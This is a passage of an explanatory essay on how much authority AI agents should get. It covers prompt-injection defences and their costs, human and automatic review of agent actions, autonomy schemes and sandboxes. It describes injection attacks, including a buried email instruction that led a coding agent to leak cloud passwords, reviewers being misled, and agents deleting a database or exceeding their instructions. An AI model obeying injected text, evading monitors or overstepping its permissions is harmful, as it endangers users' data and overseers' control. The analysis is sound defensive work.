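The formula's figure of 150 clean runs is right only if errors are isolated. An agent that misreads the refund policy or obeys a malicious message may make the same mistake all day, and the manager should then use the whole day's possible loss as L. If the agent handles 1,000 tasks a day and refunds are capped at $5,000 a day, she needs 7,500 clean runs, or about eight days. Without the cap, the agent could lose $100,000 in a day, and she needs 150,000 clean runs, or five months.

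It also treats p as fixed, although attackers can raise it. If outsiders have a reason to cause the loss, the company can rely on a smaller L but not on a larger n.

The formula also compares only averages, so it ignores whether the company could survive a loss. Suppose the agent destroys the unprotected database once in 2.5 million tasks, exactly the break-even rate. At 365,000 tasks a year, the company saves $730,000 on checks and loses an average of $730,000. But each year it has a 14% chance of a loss it cannot survive. A large insurer could accept that risk because it can spread such losses across many similar bets.

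Finally, the company will naturally count only its own losses in L. A leak of every customer's data would cost it $2 million, which calls for three million clean runs. If the customers together lose another $2 million, the right number is six million, but the company has no financial reason to require that many unless a law or a contract makes it pay for their losses.

These omissions all make the formula too lenient, so it is safest to use where losses are capped, survivable and mostly the company's own. Refunds under a daily cap meet those conditions, unlike control of an unprotected database.

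### Some limits are nearly free and some are very expensive

A spending cap doesn't hinder an agent's work until the agent reaches it, and removing a permission the job never uses barely hinders it. The limits that hinder the work most are those that restrict how an agent may use permissions it needs.

A much-studied example is CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. A model that sees only the user's request writes a short program for the task. An interpreter then runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks any step that breaks a security policy. A malicious email can't add a step, because the model writes the program before the email is opened.

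Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, measured what this protection costs. They ran 15 openly available models on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, chat, banking and travel tasks, with and without attacks. They compared CaMeL with their own design, CapLite, and with three systems, Progent, IPIGuard and DRIFT, in which the agent's model writes the restrictions that software then enforces. Providers usually charge by the token, a piece of text that a model reads or writes.

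| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks out of 13,935 | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 2,322 | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 676 | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 40.1% | 435 | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 35.7% | 214 | 28,100 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 0 | 17,100 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 20 | 93,700 |

CaMeL stopped more than 99% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but agents using it completed fewer than half as many tasks as they did without it. If the number of tasks the support agent completes fell by the same share, staff would have to finish another 345 tasks a day. At $6 a task, that would cost $2,070 a day, slightly more than checking everything the agent does.

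The loss in completed tasks is probably smaller with the best commercial models. Thirteen of the 15 models tested were small, and with one of them CaMeL failed to get a working program in 68% of attempts. In Google's Gemma family, the share of failed programs fell from 22.9% for the smallest model to 3.3% for the largest. *AgentSys* (2026) reports a similar completion rate for CaMeL, 30%, but with GPT-4o-mini, which is also small and now old.

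Some of the drawbacks come from the restrictions themselves, and better models won't remove them. CapLite lets an agent make a payment only if the user's request states the recipient and the amount. If a user writes "pay the attached bill", the amount is in the attachment, so the agent has to stop and ask. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 41 defences, found that most cannot support tasks in which the next step depends on what the agent reads.

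Protection also takes time and money. On 200 AgentDojo tasks, *ToolFence* (2026) measured an average of 6.3 seconds per task without a defence and 81.7 seconds with CaMeL. Its own method, which uses fixed checks for expected actions and calls a second model only for the rest, averaged 10.3 seconds. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Model fees for 17 tasks came to $5.40, or $18.37 with extra checks on what the screen showed. The higher figure is about $1.08 a task, roughly half the price of the support agent's human check.

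The support agent can get much of CaMeL's protection with less overhead because its job is narrow enough to split between one agent that reads messages and another that issues refunds. A general assistant that has to do whatever its user's emails require can't be split this way, so its owner must choose between losing many useful tasks and accepting that some attacks will work.

### People approve almost everything

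Human approval may be the simplest limit, but it can fail, which the calculation above ignored. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the coding agent's permission requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users were careless. But when the agent presented a whole plan instead of a single command, users rejected 39% of the plans.

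A controlled study gives stronger evidence. A research firm working for Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the firm replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

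The testers were not working on their own code, and people may be more careful with files they could lose. Still, the break-even calculation assumed a check that catches every disaster, so one that catches 13.6% of them is worth only 13.6% as much. For the unprotected database, a $2 check with that catch rate is worth the money only if the agent would otherwise destroy the data more than once in 340,000 tasks.

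Companies have tried asking people for approval less often. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox that limits which folders an agent can change and which servers it can contact, so that the agent needs no approval for work inside those boundaries. The sandbox needs both boundaries because an agent with open network access could send out stolen passwords, and one with open file access could break out of the sandbox. The sandbox reduced permission requests by 84%, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*.

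Anthropic and OpenAI now offer a second model to review the requests that remain. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the version in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In the paper's illustration of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox. The reviewer approves 713 of the other 720 and refuses seven. After four of the refusals, the agent finds a safer way to continue, so it interrupts the user three times instead of 720.

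The automatic reviewers catch far more than the testers did, but their error rates vary widely from test to test:

| Reviewer | What it had to catch | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Paid testers | One dangerous command each | 86% |
| Anthropic's | The same 1,053 commands | 11% |
| Anthropic's | 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 17% |
| Anthropic's | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
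| OpenAI's | Artificial cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 9.7% |
| OpenAI's | Artificial prompt injections | 0.7% |

The 17% comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. It is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Requests like this are hard to judge, and Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a miss rate of 81% in an outside test of 128 ambiguous scenarios.

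A company can reduce misses if it accepts more false alarms. Anthropic uses a quick filter followed by slower reasoning about whatever the filter flags. The filter alone missed 6.6% of the 52 real cases and wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Adding the slower stage cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Using both stages suits a programmer who wants few interruptions. The company with the support agent might prefer the filter alone, since having a person review 85 false alarms would cost only $170 a day.

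In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models with automatic review on. But the attempts covered only 72 scenarios, each run ten times. If the repeats add little information, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 4% on the failure rate. The testers had also tuned the attacks against an older model, and an attacker who tuned them against the current models would probably do better.

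Keeping a human check alongside the automatic reviewer would have helped little in the study of 1,053 testers. The humans caught six of the 116 commands that the reviewer missed, which would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% for the reviewer alone to 89.6% for both. If the two had failed independently, the humans would have caught about 16. A second check, like a backup part in an aircraft, adds less when it tends to fail in the same cases as the first.

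Anthropic nevertheless tells users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which is reasonable if such reviews are rare. Users who reject 39% of plans are capable of scrutiny, and they are more likely to read an important request if they see one a week than if they see 50 in an afternoon.

Even a good reviewer reduces risk much less than a good limit. A reviewer that misses 17% of dangerous actions makes the average loss about six times smaller. Separate backups make the loss of the database 250 times smaller, and an attacker can't undo that with a cleverly worded message. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their reviewer doesn't guarantee security, because red teams found ways to mislead it, and that it doesn't defend against a model that hides its intentions.

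The two companies differ in how firmly they fix the outer limit. OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, explains that the reviewer replaces only the person who approves requests, while the sandbox and its file and network limits stay the same. Anthropic has "hard denies", which are actions its reviewer should never approve, such as sending secrets to an outside server. These are useful, but they don't firmly limit the agent's authority, because a user can still run such an action by leaving automatic mode, and the reviewer that enforces the rule is itself a model that makes mistakes.

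### Schemes that let evidence buy authority

Several schemes describe how an agent could earn more freedom. The most important thing about each is whether it keeps some limit in place however well the agent scores.

Staged rollout is the most familiar approach. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's life into six phases, from specification to monitoring, and requires set evidence before the agent can move from one to the next. For instance, an agent can't be released while any critical failure found in testing remains unresolved. The evidence an agent needs depends on how much harm it could do. In the most dangerous group, which includes medical and infrastructure agents, a person must always be able to step in before harm becomes irreversible.

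That last requirement limits an agent's authority however well it scores on tests. Syed and colleagues want the time allowed for a person to react to depend on the fastest way the agent could do harm. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, so a person would have to approve such a command beforehand. Below the most dangerous group, good evidence and monitoring can largely justify giving an agent more authority. Syed and colleagues say that nobody has validated the proposed scheme.

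Staged rollout, which releases an agent to a small share of customers first, works well for harm that grows with the number of tasks, such as bad refunds, but poorly for harm that a single action can do. If the support agent handles only 1% of the company's tasks, it can still delete the whole database on any of them. Evidence also accumulates 100 times more slowly, so the 30,000 clean runs would take eight years instead of a month.

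Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by what remains for the user to do. Applied to the support agent, they would look like this:

| Level | User's role | How the company would handle a refund |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | An employee handles the case and asks the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | The employee and the agent share the work, and the employee can take over at any point |
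| 3 | Consultant | The agent handles the case and asks for the employee's advice |
| 4 | Approver | The agent stops only when it gets stuck or reaches an action that needs approval |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the employee can only watch or switch it off |

They argue that developers should choose an agent's level of autonomy deliberately instead of raising it whenever a model improves. They also propose that an outside body, such as a government institute, certify agents. A developer would submit an agent with an "autonomy case" arguing that it stays at or below a given level. If the body's own tests supported this, it would certify the highest level at which the agent may operate with those tools in that environment. If the developer then gave the agent a new database tool, the certificate would be invalid until renewed.

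The certificate limits an agent's autonomy but not its authority. A level 2 agent may hold a password that lets it erase everything, while a level 5 agent may have only a calculator. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five levels and calls for stricter governance at the higher ones, so it could miss the level 2 agent with the password. Shajari's similar scale avoids this gap by letting an agent act alone only within fixed limits on its authority.

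The test that Feng and colleagues suggest for assigning autonomy levels could rate a clumsy agent with no restraint as less autonomous than it is. An evaluator first runs the agent without help, then gradually adds human involvement until the agent reaches a chosen success rate. An agent that succeeds alone counts as level 5, but one that fails alone gets a lower level even if nothing in its design makes it wait for a person. The success rate also counts a lost database as one failed task, the same as a harmless failure.

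Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of agent security, propose a rule that compares trust with risk before every action. Its measure of risk ignores likelihood and considers only impact:

risk = max(confidentiality, irreversibility, scope)

The three scores describe how sensitive the data is, how hard the action is to undo, and how far its effects could spread. Risk is the highest of the three, so a low score on one can't offset a high score on another. Trust is the product of scores between 0 and 1 for things like where the agent's information came from and how reliable its tools are. It describes the agent's present situation, so a long clean record doesn't directly raise it. In the simplest version, the agent may act if risk is no greater than trust. In the fuller version, trust divided by risk must reach a threshold, normally above 1.

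That threshold determines whether a ceiling remains. In one example, a hidden message in an advertisement tells an agent to transfer money. Shi and colleagues give the transfer a risk of 1.0 and set the threshold at 1.5. Since trust can never exceed 1, the agent could not make the transfer by itself, whatever the evidence. Under the simpler rule, perfect trust would permit any action.

The ceiling seems to be an unintended result of the numbers. In another example, a phone agent trying to buy tickets tapped the screen so fast that payment and messaging services froze users' accounts. Shi and colleagues give its plan a trust of 0.18 and a risk of 0.9, so its trust-to-risk ratio is 0.2, below the threshold of 1.2. One of their remedies is to slow the taps to human speed. But even if that raised the plan's score from 0.2 to a perfect 1, trust would rise only to 0.9 and the ratio to 1.0, so the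 rule would still block the purchase.

Taking the maximum can also hide large reductions in the possible damage. Suppose deleting the support agent's database scores 1.0 for irreversibility and 0.9 for scope. Separate backups might cut irreversibility to 0.2, but the risk would fall only to 0.9, even though the possible loss in dollars would be 250 times smaller. And in the money-transfer example, the system responds by asking the user to confirm, which does little to limit the damage if that person approves 97% of requests.

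Shi and colleagues also prove that no program can determine, for every possible agent, whether it will ever break its permissions, because such a program could solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing showed no program can do. They conclude that fixed permissions cannot be enough. The proof shows only that nobody can always predict what an agent will try. A database can block all deletions from an agent's account without anyone predicting whether the agent will attempt one.

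### Treating agents as companies treat people

Critics of the assumed-failure rule can fairly say that companies don't treat people this way. A new employee who does simple tasks well gets more responsibility, and a firm that assumed every employee was about to sabotage it could hardly function. Trębacz and colleagues hope that agents will one day have "the same level of permissions as employees", and add in a footnote that this could happen as early as late 2026.

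But employees with excellent records face fixed limits too. A shop assistant may need a manager's approval for a large refund, many companies require two signatures on big payments, and the clerk who adds a new supplier is often not allowed to approve its invoices. Barings, a British bank, did not divide duties this way in Singapore, where its trader Nick Leeson also controlled the records of his own trades. He appeared to be making large profits, mainly because he could hide his losses in those records. The hidden losses reached £827 million, and the bank collapsed in 1995.

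So an agent with the same permissions as an employee would still have caps and dual sign-off. Its caps may need to be lower, because an agent might process 1,000 refunds a day and an employee 50, and a trick that works on one copy of a model will probably work on all of them. An internal exercise at Anthropic shows that employees and agents both need some limits. A researcher emailed an employee a harmless-looking prompt to run, which contained a buried instruction to send cloud passwords to an outside server. The coding agent sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic notes that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same, and that only limits on files and network connections would have stopped either.

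A harder objection is that withholding useful authority also does harm. Customers wait, faults last longer, and people spend time on work that an agent could do. Anthropic writes that a year earlier it would have refused to give its agent enough access to take down an internal service, but that such access is now routine and its developers get more done. It argues that as agents improve, what is lost by not using them grows until it outweighs the risk, provided the possible damage is capped. Teams that use automatic review also submit about 25% more code changes, though this may be because productive teams adopted it sooner.

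The break-even formula can account for this, because b should include everything the company loses by waiting for a person. Suppose an agent repairs live databases, an outage costs $1,000 a minute, and an engineer takes ten minutes to respond. Then b is $10,000. If a bad repair could cost $20,000, six clean repairs are enough to justify letting the agent act alone. If it could cost $5 million, the company needs 1,500 clean repairs, which would take 29 years at one outage a week. The critics are right that the company should require less evidence when the authority is more valuable. But it may never gather enough evidence unless it first protects the backups, which would limit the damage and let the agent act alone within weeks.

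The last objection is that constant approval requests make people careless. The evidence for this is strong, but it applies only to limits that rely on approval requests. A sandbox reduces the number of requests, and withholding a permission entirely means there is no request to approve.

Strict limits can still backfire if users can remove them. Trębacz and colleagues found that frustrated users switched to a mode with no sandbox at all, or wrote rules that approved every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent do almost anything. One user had permanently approved a command that starts a second, unrestricted copy of the agent. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent began a quarter of their interactive sessions with permission checks turned off.

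Users therefore must not be able to switch off the limits on an agent's permissions when they become annoying, and the limits must leave enough room for ordinary work that few users will want to. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes such an arrangement for the company's own staff. Administrators require the agent to run in a sandbox and block network destinations they don't want it to reach. Within those limits, the agent does routine work without interruption and needs approval only to contact an unfamiliar site or take a riskier step.
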